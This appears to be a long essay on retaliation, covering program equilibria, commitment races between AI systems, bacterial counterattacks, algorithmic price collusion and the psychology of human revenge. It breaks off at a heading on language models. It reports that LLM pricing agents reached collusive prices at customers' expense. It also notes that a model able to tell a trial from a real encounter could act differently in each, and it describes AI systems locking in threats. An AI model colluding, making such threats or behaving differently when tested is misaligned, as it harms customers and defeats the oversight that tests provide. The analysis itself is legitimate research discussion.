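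This equilibrium is fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that if two programmers had the same idea but wrote it slightly differently, their programs would defect against each other. One alternative is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs cooperate, but each must be able to prove things about the other's code.

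In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that does not use proofs. It cooperates outright with a small fixed probability, ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the simulated move, much as tit for tat copies a real one. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of the programs cooperates outright. Each earlier program in the chain then cooperates too, including the one making the real move. With ε at 5%, a chain averages 20 runs, including the real one.

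If the other program always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only with probability ε. A program that occasionally defects gains 2 each time it defects against cooperation. But its defections also show up when Oesterheld's program simulates it, which happens with probability 1 − ε, and it loses 3 for each cooperative move it misses out on as a result. Defecting therefore brings no net gain if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, or ε ≤ 1/3. A generous tit-for-tat player with a very patient partner has the same limit on forgiveness. The method is harder to extend to larger groups. With three players, each simulation sets off almost two more, so the simulations can multiply without end.

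Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games, which shows that players who meet only once can reach essentially the same payoffs as patient players in a repeated game. Each program plays its agreed part if the other programs are the agreed ones, and otherwise it punishes. The punishment doesn't have to be in the owner's interest by then, because the program carries it out regardless.

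B could therefore solve the taking game with one line of code that hits back if A takes. A reads it and refrains. B needs no anger, reputation or future dealings with A, and doesn't have to settle the dispute about rationality, because B has no decision left to make. But A must be able to read the code and be sure that this code will run and that B can't replace it afterwards. The theorem also covers outcomes that are bad for B, such as a program equilibrium in which A's program takes regardless of what B's program contains, and B's program doesn't retaliate.

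### The race to commit

The prediction example quietly favoured B, because A predicted B's policy and adapted to it. A could instead commit to taking regardless. In this table, A's payoff comes first:

| | B decides after A moves | B has committed to hitting back |
|---|---|---|
| A adapts to B | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |
| A has committed to taking | 4, −4 | −2, −5 |

B gains 4 by committing if A can still adapt, but loses 1 if A has already committed. A gains from committing only if B learns of it in time to decide against retaliating. Each therefore wants to commit first and to make sure the other knows. Functional decision theory doesn't determine who commits first. If B knew that A would take regardless of B's policy, a policy of retaliation wouldn't stop A, and B would do better not to retaliate.

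Parfit imagines two people on a desert island. One has become disposed to carry out every threat, to enslave the other, who has become disposed to ignore every threat, to stay free. In a careless moment, the first threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. It made sense for each person to acquire their disposition, but if neither can change now, both will die.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries that advanced AI systems could do something similar on a larger scale. An agent that cares only about consequences, he argues, will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to any credible threat unless it has a reputation to protect. The outcome depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment before making its own, so each has a reason to commit early, while it still knows very little. In his example, two AI systems each resolve to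 punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above a certain standard of fair division as bullying, and the other uses a slightly different standard. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into war.

Kokotajlo thinks that AI systems could make such commitments more easily than people can. A person can rarely take on a lifelong vendetta at will, but an AI system might be able to rewrite its own code. He says that he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

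*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes a remedy that keeps the commitments but adds a way to avoid the fight. Each player submits a default program and a rule for renegotiating. If the rules all select the same alternative outcome, and it is at least as good for everyone as the default outcome and better for someone, the programs play that instead. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

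In the taking game, if both players have committed, the default is −2 for A and −5 for B. Both would be better off if A gave up taking, which gives each of them 0, or if B gave up hitting back, which gives A 4 and B −4. If each program accepts only the outcome its owner prefers, they don't agree and the fight goes ahead. But if B's program agrees to give up hitting back, A can commit to taking without risk, and the threat no longer deters. To preserve deterrence, B should accept only alternatives that leave A no better off than if A had refrained from taking. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published an agenda for further work on such improvements in April 2026.

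Another idea is to give agents a waiting period in which they can revoke their commitments after seeing what others have announced, though they might then race to exploit the deadline. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent AI could escape pressure from others by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining, more modest claim is that the proposal might prevent disaster when two commitments conflict only slightly, as when one side insists on 52 units out of 100 and the other on 50.

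### Commitments by real AI agents

Simple programs can already make binding threats and promises if both sides can read them and neither can change them, as with contracts that run automatically on a blockchain. Language models are harder to trust in this way because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can find a policy of retaliation by reading those numbers, as they could by reading a simple program's code.

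Simulation avoids part of this difficulty. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that simulation works even against programs that are hard to interpret, because a player only has to run the other program and see what it does. A could run a copy of B's model many times and count how often it retaliates. If it retaliated in more than two-thirds of the trials, A would do better to refrain.

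A can learn from the trials only if the copy has the same instructions as the real agent, B's owner doesn't swap the model afterwards, and the model can't distinguish a trial from the real encounter. If it could, it might retaliate in every trial but not after the real theft, and A would be no better informed than someone facing a calm person who has learned to look furious.

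## Do things without emotions retaliate?

Tit for tat retaliated against every defection in Axelrod's tournaments, and nobody thinks the program was angry. But a person had written it to retaliate, and retaliation that nobody designed is harder to explain. Some bacteria have evolved a form of it, and economists have reported that simple pricing programs learned it by trial and error.

### Bacteria that fire back

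*Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects people with cystic fibrosis, has a weapon called the type VI secretion system. A sheath inside the cell contracts and drives a needle carrying toxins into a neighbouring cell. The cholera bacterium, *Vibrio cholerae*, fires a similar weapon at random, but *Pseudomonas* uses its main antibacterial version only to counterattack.

*Tit-for-tat* (Basler, Ho and Mekalanos, 2013) reports that *Pseudomonas* killed cholera bacteria much more readily if the cholera bacteria were firing needles of their own. In an experiment described in Harvard Medical School's *Bacterial battlefield*, researchers mixed *Pseudomonas* with armed and disarmed cholera bacteria. The *Pseudomonas* attacked the armed ones and left the others alone. Each counterattack came from the point where a needle had struck the *Pseudomonas* cell.

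The response doesn't require an attacker, though. In *Pseudomonas aeruginosa assembles H1-T6SS in response to physical and chemical damage*, Brüderlin, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2025) pressed the tip of a microscope probe into the cells. After about 13 seconds, the cells began building their weapons, mostly in line with the probe, and usually fired several times. When the force was just enough to pierce the outer membrane, 88% of clear punctures led to a response. A chemical that damages only the outer membrane had the same effect.

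Kolesnikov, Berneiser and colleagues (2026), in *Membrane damage induces TagQ/TagR complex-mediated H1-T6SS assembly in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, worked out part of the mechanism. Membrane damage makes two proteins join up, and the pair probably brings together two copies of an enzyme. The enzyme then activates a protein that starts the weapon's assembly. The researchers found no other protein that the enzyme acts on, so the signal seems only to set off the weapon, whereas even a functional emotion would normally affect behaviour in several ways.

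When the damage comes from another cell, the response still counts as retaliation, even though nothing in *Pseudomonas* represents a neighbour or a wrong.

### Aim rather than deterrence

A bacterium that retaliates is at a disadvantage because its enemy attacks first. Smith, Brodmann and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of tit-for-tat in bacteria via the type VI secretion system*, used a computer model to find out when retaliation is beneficial despite this. Simulated cells grow on a surface until they run out of food. Carrying the weapon (the secretion system) slows a cell's growth by 5%, and firing it 50 times an hour slows growth by another 5%. Cells are immune to their own strain's toxins, and in the standard version two hits from another strain kill a cell.

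Smith and colleagues matched several kinds of retaliating cell against cells that fire at random:

| How the cell retaliates | Result against random firing |
|---|---|
| Fires back once per hit | Usually loses if the random attackers fire at a suitable rate |
| Fires back twice per hit | Wins at every firing rate tested |
| Fires back twice, but a single hit kills | Does no better than firing back once |
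| Fires back twice, in random directions | Loses unless firing is very costly |
| Fires back twice with aim, but pays as much as a random attacker | Wins by a smaller margin |

So retaliation works in this model if a cell can survive the first hit, fire back more than once and aim. Avoiding unnecessary shots also helps, but aim matters more. Random attackers mostly miss because they have no information about where their enemies are. A retaliating cell gets that information from the incoming needle.

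The model led Smith and colleagues to expect that real *Pseudomonas* cells fire back more than once, which nobody had checked. They measured 500 counterattacks, in which cells fired one to six times from the same spot within five minutes, with a median of two. They saw no repeated firing by cholera bacteria. *Pseudomonas* can also survive several hits. *Mechanisms of Pseudomonas aeruginosa resistance to type VI secretion system attacks* (Tejada-Arranz, Plack and colleagues, 2025) traces some of this resistance to genes controlled by one regulatory system.

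In the model, retaliation benefits a cell's strain by killing competitors, which leaves the strain more food. It can't deter the random attackers, because they fire at a fixed rate whatever happens to them. Explanations based on reputation or credible threats don't apply here because they require an opponent that can adjust its behaviour.

Counterattacks could still make neighbours less aggressive over many generations by killing the strains that fire. But this would also help unarmed bacteria, which beat retaliating cells in the model because they never provoke a counterattack and don't spend resources on a weapon. Under some conditions the contest resembles rock, paper, scissors: random attackers beat unarmed cells, cells that fire back twice beat random attackers, and unarmed cells beat those that fire back.

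### Programs that set prices

Firms that sell similar products would all profit from high prices, but each can gain customers by undercutting the others. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of a price war can keep them from doing so. In 2020, economists reported that simple programs could learn such behaviour without instructions to cooperate and without communicating. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, an early method of learning from rewards. Each program chose among 15 prices and could see only the prices that it and its rival had charged in the previous period. It therefore faced 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and it kept an estimate of the long-run value of each price in each situation. After trying a price, it updated that estimate:

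new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ is the discount factor, set at 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. Their behavior typically took hundreds of thousands of periods to stabilize.

By then, profits were 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program lowered its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to the earlier level, mostly within five to seven periods. For example, the rival lowered its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, when the competitive price was 1.47. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the profits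 of the program that made it, typically by 3–4% in the long run.

No pair learned grim trigger, probably because the programs tried random prices during training, and permanent punishment would have left them stuck at low prices. Programs with no memory of past prices, which therefore could not punish price cuts, earned only slightly more than competitive profits, as did programs that gave little weight to future profits. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, which benefited both firms at their customers' expense.

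### Was it punishment?

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) casts doubt on that conclusion. The researchers trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and confirmed that when one program cuts its price, its rival lowers its own price and then raises it again. But when they forced a program to raise its price, the rival reacted in much the same way in 960 of the pairs. A higher price benefits the rival by sending it customers, so the rival was not reacting to harm.

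Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also reinterpret the return to high prices. In nine pairs out of ten, the programs ended up at the same prices, or in the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same and took it to show that programs could restart cooperation after any disruption. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the return is therefore weak evidence of punishment, because it would follow any change. When they paired programs that had trained separately and let them learn no further, the gap between the programs' prices and the competitive level shrank by 80%.

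A rule can deter price cuts even if it also reacts to price rises, so it matters more whether a program could gain by departing from its usual prices. A single-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the best possible plan against each partner, which could change prices over many periods, raised profits by 17.5% on average. The programs had kept their prices high without having learned these plans.

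Calvano and colleagues' figures were more favourable. In about half the sessions of their main experiment, neither program could gain by changing its strategy, and the average loss from not choosing the best strategy was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute these figures, but in all except one of their own pairs, at least one program could have gained by changing strategy. The difference may be partly because they trained most of their programs for a fixed period with regular restarts, instead of until their behaviour settled.

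Programs of this kind can in principle learn real punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning leads firms to use grim trigger. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote punishment rules by hand and found that the programs' tables could store them. It is doubtful, however, that ordinary training produced such a rule.

### High prices without threats

High prices don't prove retaliation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers. The first uses a no-regret algorithm, a learning rule that in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have. The second then draws its prices from a fixed distribution, so it never reacts to what the first does.

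Suppose that production is free, buyers pay at most 1 and the cheaper seller gets every sale. The second seller charges 1 about 37% of the time and otherwise charges less, but never below 0.37. It can choose these lower prices so that the first seller expects to earn 0.37 at any price from 0.37 to just under 1. A slight adjustment then makes a price just under 1 the most profitable for the first seller, which learns to charge it and makes a sale whenever the second charges 1. The second seller makes all the other sales and also earns about 0.37 on average. Buyers therefore pay about 0.74 on average, although ordinary competition would push the price close to zero.

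Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that some combinations of this type are equilibria, so neither seller would gain by switching to a different algorithm. The first seller would eventually lower its prices if the second did, but only because lower prices would then earn it more. Two sellers may therefore both keep their prices high even though neither has a rule for punishing the other, so high prices alone don't establish a motive or a threat.

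Language models are a less clear case because they write out reasons for their prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of models to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and a later version of the study found the same with GPT-5.2. They tended to follow a rival's low price with low prices for several periods and a high price with high ones, so unlike the Q-learning programs, they treated price cuts and rises differently.

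The models' written reasoning often mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected their choices, Fish and colleagues stopped a run, replaced a model's latest reasoning with text from another run that advised against starting a price war, and let it continue. Prices then rose substantially. This is good evidence that written expectations of retaliation influenced the models' prices, but it is not evidence that the models were afraid. Fish and colleagues put "fear" in quotation marks.

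### Agents with "guilt"

Researchers sometimes name a rule in a simple program after an emotion. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) studies agents that play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that cooperates loses *c* points and gives its partner *b* points. Some agents have "guilt", a rule that makes them lose γ points after they defect. Unlike retaliation, which penalizes another agent for defecting, this rule penalizes an agent for its own defection.

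The most successful guilty agents defect in the first round and accept a penalty for it only if their partner accepts one too. Both then cooperate for the remaining nine rounds. If the partner doesn't accept a penalty, they keep defecting, which protects them from exploitation. Checking whether the partner accepts one also lowers their payoff, by *s*.

With *b* at 2 and *c* at 1, these agents do better than ordinary defectors, in a large population split evenly between the two, if γ + 11*s* is less than 9. They also do better than agents that take the guilt penalty for every defection but never stop defecting if 9γ − *s* is more than 9. If checking does not lower an agent's payoff (*s* = 0), the guilt penalty γ must therefore be between 1 and 9. If *s* is 0.5, the range shrinks to between about 1.06 and 3.5, and if *s* is above about 0.72, no value of γ meets both conditions. When the guilt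 penalty is too small, an agent can keep accepting it and defecting, as a company might treat fines as a normal expense.

In simulations where every agent could meet every other, this conditional guilt spread only if checking reduced an agent's payoff by a small amount. Agents that felt guilty whatever their partner did died out because defectors exploited them. Conditional guilt did much better on a grid of 900 agents that interacted only with their four nearest neighbours. At the same values of *b* and *c*, and with a small payoff reduction for checking, it dominated when guilt reduced an agent's payoff by about 1 to 8. Unconditional guilt also became common in networks with a few highly connected agents when *b* was 4, because guilty agents could cluster.

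Cimpeanu and colleagues call the rule "guilt", but every calculation would be the same if they had called the lost points a deposit or an entry fee. Their general model counts an agent's offences and deducts points once the count reaches a threshold, which is slightly more like a lasting emotional state. But the agents they simulate either lose points after every defection or never lose them, so guilt never builds up.

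The word "guilt" is more useful in the hypothesis that people evolved guilt because others are willing to cooperate with someone who visibly accepts a loss. The simulations support this only if others can tell that the loss is real. The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock points out in Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* that a chatbot loses nothing by apologising: "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry." The simulated agents can't fake their losses, so the model leaves out the mimicry that makes angry threats hard to trust. It also starts with guilty agents already present and doesn't explain where the first ones came from.

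### From bacteria to people

One clear case is enough to refute the claim that all retaliation needs emotion, and *Pseudomonas* is a better case than the pricing programs. When another cell damages it, it counterattacks and kills that cell, and biologists can explain the whole process, from the membrane to the needle, without mentioning feelings.

Human revenge may work differently. People can usually see their attacker, so they don't need to be hit to find out where to aim. Their opponents can also learn from retaliation, which makes deterrence a more plausible benefit for people than for *Pseudomonas*. Even where people and bacteria gain from retaliating for similar reasons, anger could still motivate people to do it.

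Most of these cases also differ from the taking game, where B's behaviour was puzzling because B lost something by hitting back and gained no material benefit. *Pseudomonas* normally gains by killing a competitor, and a pricing program will face the same rival again in the next period. The closest parallel is a duel between sister cells. Kolesnikov and colleagues note that *Pseudomonas* cells of the same strain can keep firing at each other for a long time, although they are immune to each other's toxins. Both cells use energy on these attacks without harming the other.

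The duel shows that a response that evolved because it was usually useful can also occur when it is useless. Defenders of the evolutionary account of anger say something similar about people who take revenge when nobody is left to deter. In bacteria, a few proteins are enough to produce this pattern. Anger may produce it in people, but it would then be one of several possible mechanisms.

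## What moves people and other animals to take revenge?

*Pseudomonas* benefits from retaliating because it can aim its counterattacks. In the best-known evolutionary theory of human revenge, the benefit is deterrence. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013), in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, propose that humans have an evolved revenge system, which spread because people who retaliated were attacked less often afterwards. They also propose a forgiveness system, which restrains revenge when the attacker is worth keeping as a friend or partner.

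### The weight others give your welfare

The theory relies on a quantity called the welfare tradeoff ratio, which measures how much one person values another's welfare relative to their own. *A neurocomputational variable on welfare tradeoffs explains the function and form of cyberaggression* (2023) expresses it as an inequality. A will do something that brings A a benefit *b* and costs you *c* if

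*b* > *w* × *c*,

where *w* is the weight A gives your welfare. If *w* is 1, your losses count as much as A's gains. If *w* is 1/2, A will cost you up to 2 units to gain 1. If *w* is negative, A will even pay to hurt you.

In the taking game, A gains 4 by making B lose 4, so A's *w* for B must be below 1. If A had taken something worth only 1 to A but 4 to B, *w* would have to be below 1/4. The theory implies that B should resent the second theft more, although B loses 4 in both cases. It also explains why people care whether a harm was deliberate, since an accident is not evidence about *w*.

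Revenge is supposed to make attackers raise *w* because the victim might find out how they behave and respond to it, not because they have become fonder of the victim. McCullough and colleagues distinguish this kind of regard from the regard people have for someone in any case. An employee may, for example, be careful around a feared colleague at work but run the same colleague down in private.

There is good evidence that the prospect of retaliation restrains people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Proposers typically offer about 40% of the money, but give only about 28% when the other player cannot refuse. In a 1977 experiment, male students chose weaker electric shocks for someone who had insulted their essays if they expected to change places afterwards.

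People seeking revenge also respond to onlookers. When two men argue in the street, the presence of a third person doubles the chance that the argument turns violent. In a survey of 186 societies, 90% practised blood feuds or personal revenge, or had formally replaced them with courts. All this would be expected if revenge evolved to deter. But people might behave the same way if they had simply learned from experience that retaliation works.

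### What a motive is for and what a person wants

Wiegman's distinction between motive and function applies here, because an avenger may want only to see the other person suffer, even if that desire evolved because it deterred attacks. McCullough (2015) blurs this distinction in *What Does Revenge Want?* by writing that "revenge wants deterrence". The theory depends only on the claim about evolution, so it allows for pointless revenge, such as aggression towards a rude driver one will never meet again.

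McCullough and colleagues define revenge as harm produced by a system that evolved to deter, so revenge has a deterrent function by definition. But evidence can settle whether the retaliation we see in people comes from such a system.

Colin Holbrook, Daniel Fessler and Matthew Gervais doubt that people have a special mental system for revenge. They agree that anger evolved to deter harm, but think that general abilities, such as foreseeing consequences and guarding one's reputation, explain the rest of revenge. People give more to charity and fight more when others are watching, which suggests a general concern with reputation rather than one specific to revenge. McCullough and colleagues reply that general abilities don't explain why people respond to harm with anger instead of joy. Since both sides think anger evolved to deter harm, they disagree mainly about how many mechanisms to count.

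McCullough and colleagues regard emotions as computations that take in information about a harm and produce a motive to respond. On this view, explaining revenge by anger need not conflict with explaining it by a calculation of costs and benefits, because anger may be how the brain does the calculation. The costs and benefits would be those our ancestors faced, so the resulting revenge can still be irrational today.

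### Paying to punish strangers

In 2002, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported the best-known experiment on costly punishment. They used a public goods game, in which each member of a group can keep some money or put it into a common pool. The experimenter increases the pool and divides it equally among all members, whatever they put in. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each member earns most by contributing nothing.

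After each round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, players could pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group. The groups changed every round, so nobody met the same person twice. As Elster (2005) explains, punishers therefore couldn't benefit if the offender behaved better later, although the offender's next partners could. People still punished free riders. Cooperation flourished when punishment was possible and broke down when it wasn't. Fehr and Gächter called this punishment altruistic and attributed it to negative emotions towards free riders.

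McCullough and colleagues think people punished free riders out of revenge. The free riders had cost the punishers money, and the benefit to later partners may have been a side effect. One way to test this is to see whether people punish when someone else is the victim. In *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013) found that victims of unfairness punished but witnesses did not. The witnesses mostly envied the unfair person's gains and showed little moral anger. In an experiment by Jeffrey Carpenter and Peter Matthews, 90% of participants never punished outside their own group, and participants spent about seven times as much on punishing low contributors inside their group as on punishing those outside it.

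People sometimes take revenge even when they know it can't deter anyone. The economist Herbert Gintis thinks that people absorb the moral norms of their community and often punish a wrong because it is wrong, whoever suffered it. He disputes the usual explanation, which is that revenge evolved as a deterrent when our ancestors lived in small groups and nearly always met again. People today readily tell whether their reputation is at stake and cooperate more when it is, and Gintis argues that they are unlikely to have evolved this ability if reputation had always been at stake. He also argues that hunter-gatherers can act unobserved, for instance by hiding a kill, and that prehistoric people did not spend their lives among the same companions.

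Being cheated may make people angry even when they know that the cheat will never return. McCullough and colleagues compare this to the behavior of marmots in part of Colorado. Wolves disappeared from the area in the 1930s, but the marmots still stop feeding and hide when researchers show them a life-sized picture of a wolf.

The example shows that punishment could have evolved as a deterrent even if it is sometimes useless. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (2021) presents a model in which retaliation evolves despite harming the retaliator, because it builds a reputation. This happens even when others have to give something up to learn about recent punishments. But as McCullough and colleagues acknowledge, someone who thinks that punishment evolved to help others could also say that laboratory conditions trigger it when it serves no purpose. Punishment of strangers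 therefore doesn't show which theory is right. The behavior of witnesses is more informative, but the evidence on it is mixed.

### Punishing someone who will never know

Fehr and Gächter's punishers could still hope that the offender would behave better outside the laboratory. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) removed this possibility in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*. In their experiment, 111 men in Zurich each played 54 games, with different partners every time. In each game, the participant and a bystander each entrusted 5 Swiss francs to a trustee, and the experimenters multiplied the money. The trustee chose whether to return 0%, 25% or 50% to one of them, while a computer set the amount for the other. The participant then received another 5 francs and could spend any of it to punish the trustee, who lost 0.20 francs for every 0.10 spent.

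In some games the trustee would learn of the punishment. In others it was hidden, and trustees could not work it out from their earnings because they didn't know how much they had received in the first place. In a further set of games, the computer made all the decisions for the trustee. Different motives lead to different predictions about when people will punish a low return more than a high one:

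| Motive | Trustee learns of it | Trustee never learns | Computer chose the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Yes | No | No |
| Taste for revenge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spite or dislike of inequality | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Participants punished trustees more for returning nothing than for returning a fair share, even when the punishment was hidden. They punished less if a computer had chosen the amount returned, so envy or a dislike of inequality can't fully explain the result. This is strong evidence of a taste for revenge, though perhaps only for cheap revenge. The experimenters paid out for only one of the 54 games, chosen at random, so a franc spent on punishment cost less than two centimes on average.

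Unfairness raised the likelihood of punishment more when the trustee would find out about the punishment than when it was hidden. The effect sizes were 1.08 and 0.61, on a standard measure where 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Participants may have wanted to deter unfairness, but Crockett and colleagues point out that they may also have wanted the trustee to feel hurt on learning of the punishment.

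They also punished trustees who had cheated the bystander, which conflicts with the finding that witnesses don't punish. This punishment was weaker, and when it was hidden, there was only borderline evidence that they spent more to punish unfair trustees than fair ones. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that design flaws in many earlier experiments made witnesses look more willing to punish than they are.

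Participants' stated motives were a poor guide to their behaviour. On a five-point scale, they rated deterrence at 3.06 as a motive and retribution at only 1.75. Those who rated deterrence higher did punish more when the trustee would find out (a correlation of 0.42), but the rating for retribution had almost no correlation (0.02) with hidden punishment of deliberate unfairness. Some people may be unaware of their taste for revenge or unwilling to admit it.

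### Does revenge feel good?

People often expect revenge to make them feel better. *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) tested whether it does. In one experiment, 48 students played an investment game, each with three computer-simulated players they believed were other students. For every dollar someone invested, each of the four players got back 35 cents. One simulated player urged everybody to cooperate and then stopped investing. That player finished with $5.59, while the participants averaged $2.51.

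Some participants could then reduce another player's earnings, paying 5 cents for every 15 cents taken away. Of the 15 whose results the researchers analysed, 14 punished the free rider, spending 51 cents on average. A second group of 15 was not told about punishment. A third group imagined having the chance to punish and predicted how they would feel.

| Group | Average mood, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) |
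|---|---|
| Could punish | 3.52 |
| Never offered the chance | 4.79 |
| Predicted how punishing would feel | 4.53 |

Ten minutes after the game, the first group was also thinking more about the free rider than the second (4.33 against 2.67 on a seven-point scale). Carlsmith and colleagues conclude that punishing someone keeps the offence in mind and prolongs the bad mood. But the groups were small, and the second group never had the chance to take revenge, so the experiment doesn't show that people who pass up an opportunity for revenge feel better than those who take it.

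Later experiments by Andreas Eder and Vanessa Mitschke suggest that revenge also brings a brief pleasure. Research Features, a science magazine, describes a game in which players blast each other with noise. Electrodes on players' faces recorded signs of pleasure when the players saw pain on the face of an opponent who had treated them harshly. They showed little pleasure if that opponent looked sad, or if the opponent in pain had not provoked them. Seeing pain also made them more likely to choose a milder blast in the next round. In another game, people inclined to revenge reacted more positively when the computer punished the player who had picked on them than when it punished someone else, but more positively still when it punished nobody.

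Yu, another critic of McCullough and colleagues, suggests that revenge serves mainly to relieve present distress, not to deter future harm. If Carlsmith and colleagues are right, revenge often fails to bring lasting relief. People may still take revenge because they hope for relief, and revenge could still serve to deter harm, since a motive can protect people without making them happy.

### Thieves, intruders and the origins of payback

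Other animals retaliate too. Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and if the owner rejects the egg, the cowbirds may destroy the nest. In 2007, Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello reported that chimpanzees punished a thief who had taken their food but not a rival who was merely luckier. This suggests they were reacting to the theft and not just to having less. *Human and nonhuman norms* (2024) reports that researchers have been unable to get chimpanzees to punish on behalf of others. A chimpanzee could collapse a tray to stop a thief from getting food stolen from another chimpanzee, but didn't. Neither finding shows whether the chimpanzees felt anything like anger or expected a thief to learn from being punished.

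Wiegman thinks that the motive for payback is much older than chimpanzees and did not begin as a way to deter. McCullough and colleagues' theory requires animals to distinguish deliberate harm from accidents, and researchers have found signs of this ability in only a handful of species. Yet rats do something that looks like payback. A male rat attacks an unfamiliar male that enters his territory, trying to bite the intruder's back. If the intruder can't escape, the attacks may continue for almost an hour after he has stopped challenging the resident and is only defending himself. By then he has lost, and a rat that has lost one fight tends to give in sooner in the next, so further biting seems to add little deterrence.

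Wiegman explains such attacks with a model called the war of attrition. Two animals compete for something worth, say, 10 units to each, and both suffer steadily growing losses until one gives up. No fixed limit on losses is stable, because an animal that holds out slightly longer than everyone else would win every time. In the stable solution, each animal picks its limit at random from a distribution with an average of 10. Each wins half of its contests, so it gains 5 units on average, but it also loses 5 on average from fighting and therefore gains nothing overall.

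Animals do better if whichever arrived first keeps the territory and the other leaves. Each animal is the owner about half the time, so it gains 5 on average without fighting. But this convention collapses if owners give way when challenged. If owners instead fight for a random time drawn from the same distribution as before, an intruder that ignores the convention gains nothing on average, however long it persists. Wiegman proposes that payback began as this readiness to fight, which keeps rule-breakers from spreading through the population even if a particular owner never recovers what it lost by fighting. Memory, social norms and an understanding of others' intentions could have shaped it later.

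The proposal shows that payback could have started without any record of past wrongs. Its evidence against deterrence is weaker, because the longest attacks happen when the intruder is trapped. Outside a cage, the loser would normally run away, so a motive to attack until the intruder is gone might still deter intruders. Wiegman says his argument isn't decisive. Calling these attacks retaliation is also a stretch, since the intruder has trespassed but may not have harmed the resident in any other way.

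### When is anger the cause?

A taste for revenge could exist without any emotion behind it, so hidden punishment doesn't show that anger causes retaliation. Crockett and colleagues asked participants about their motives but not their feelings. Fehr and Gächter did ask about anger, but in imagined situations. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (2018) comes closer by measuring anger during a game with real money. People were angrier the less others had contributed, and angrier people punished more, whether each unit they spent on punishment took one unit or three from the target. But anger and punishment would also go together if unfair treatment caused each of them separately.

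Experimenters can avoid this problem by inducing emotions. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (2023) lists several experiments in which making people angry led them to punish more. Some researchers first induce an emotion unrelated to the other player, for instance with a film clip, and then give all participants the same offers. *Negative incidental emotions augment fairness sensitivity* (2016) notes that sadness and disgust have also made people reject more unfair offers. The effect is therefore causal, but it may come from feeling bad in general rather than from anger in particular.

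In an experiment by Brad Bushman, Roy Baumeister and Colleen Phillips, which Carlsmith and colleagues describe, angry people who believed that aggression relieves anger were more aggressive towards the person who had provoked them. The difference disappeared when participants thought they had taken a pill that would freeze their mood, so that aggression could not make them feel better. This is good evidence that some people retaliate to feel better, whether or not it works.

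Giving people another way to express anger can also reduce punishment. In 2005, Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser let responders in the ultimatum game send the proposer a free message. *Heartbeat and Economic Decisions* reports that these responders rejected fewer unfair offers, so the message took the place of a costly punishment. Venting may not be the whole explanation, because in the 2023 experiment on communicating emotions, expressing them reduced punishment only if the other player received the message. People may want the offender to know what they think, which would also explain why Crockett's participants punished more when the trustee would find out. However, David Dickinson and David Masclet found that several ways of venting reduced punishment in a public goods game.

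*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) provides the clearest evidence against the idea that anger drives revenge. Responders received unfair offers in the ultimatum game and in a version where rejecting an offer could not punish the proposer. They were angrier in the second version but rejected far fewer offers. Brain activity linked to violated expectations predicted who would reject an offer, but angry facial expressions did not.

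This rules out the idea that more anger always means more rejection. It is compatible with anger as Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith describe it, because their frustrated player gains only by lowering the other's payoff, and rejection under impunity doesn't lower it. Some people still reject unfair offers under impunity. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, studied these rejections under strict anonymity, to exclude concern for reputation, and attribute them to emotion. But they inferred this by ruling out other motives. These rejections also aren't retaliation, because they harm only the person who makes them.

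The evidence that emotion affects how much people retaliate therefore comes from the experiments that induce emotions, freeze moods or offer another outlet. None of them removes anger altogether, so they can't establish whether people would still retaliate without it.

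## What makes language models retaliate?

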